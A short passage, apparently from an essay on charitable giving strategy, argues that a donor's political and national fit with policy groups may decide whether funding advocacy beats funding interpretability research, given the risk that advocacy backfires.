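The donor's identity could matter more than any of this. Coefficient Giving points out that policy groups benefit from funders who suit their politics and their country, so a conservative American donor can help a conservative group in a way that Good Ventures can't. Interpretability research is worth the same whoever funds it. A donor with this advantage who thinks the chance of advocacy backfiring is well below a quarter has a good case for choosing advocacy. A donor who thinks backfiring is more likely, or who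 lacks the advantage, should probably prefer research despite the tenfold figure.
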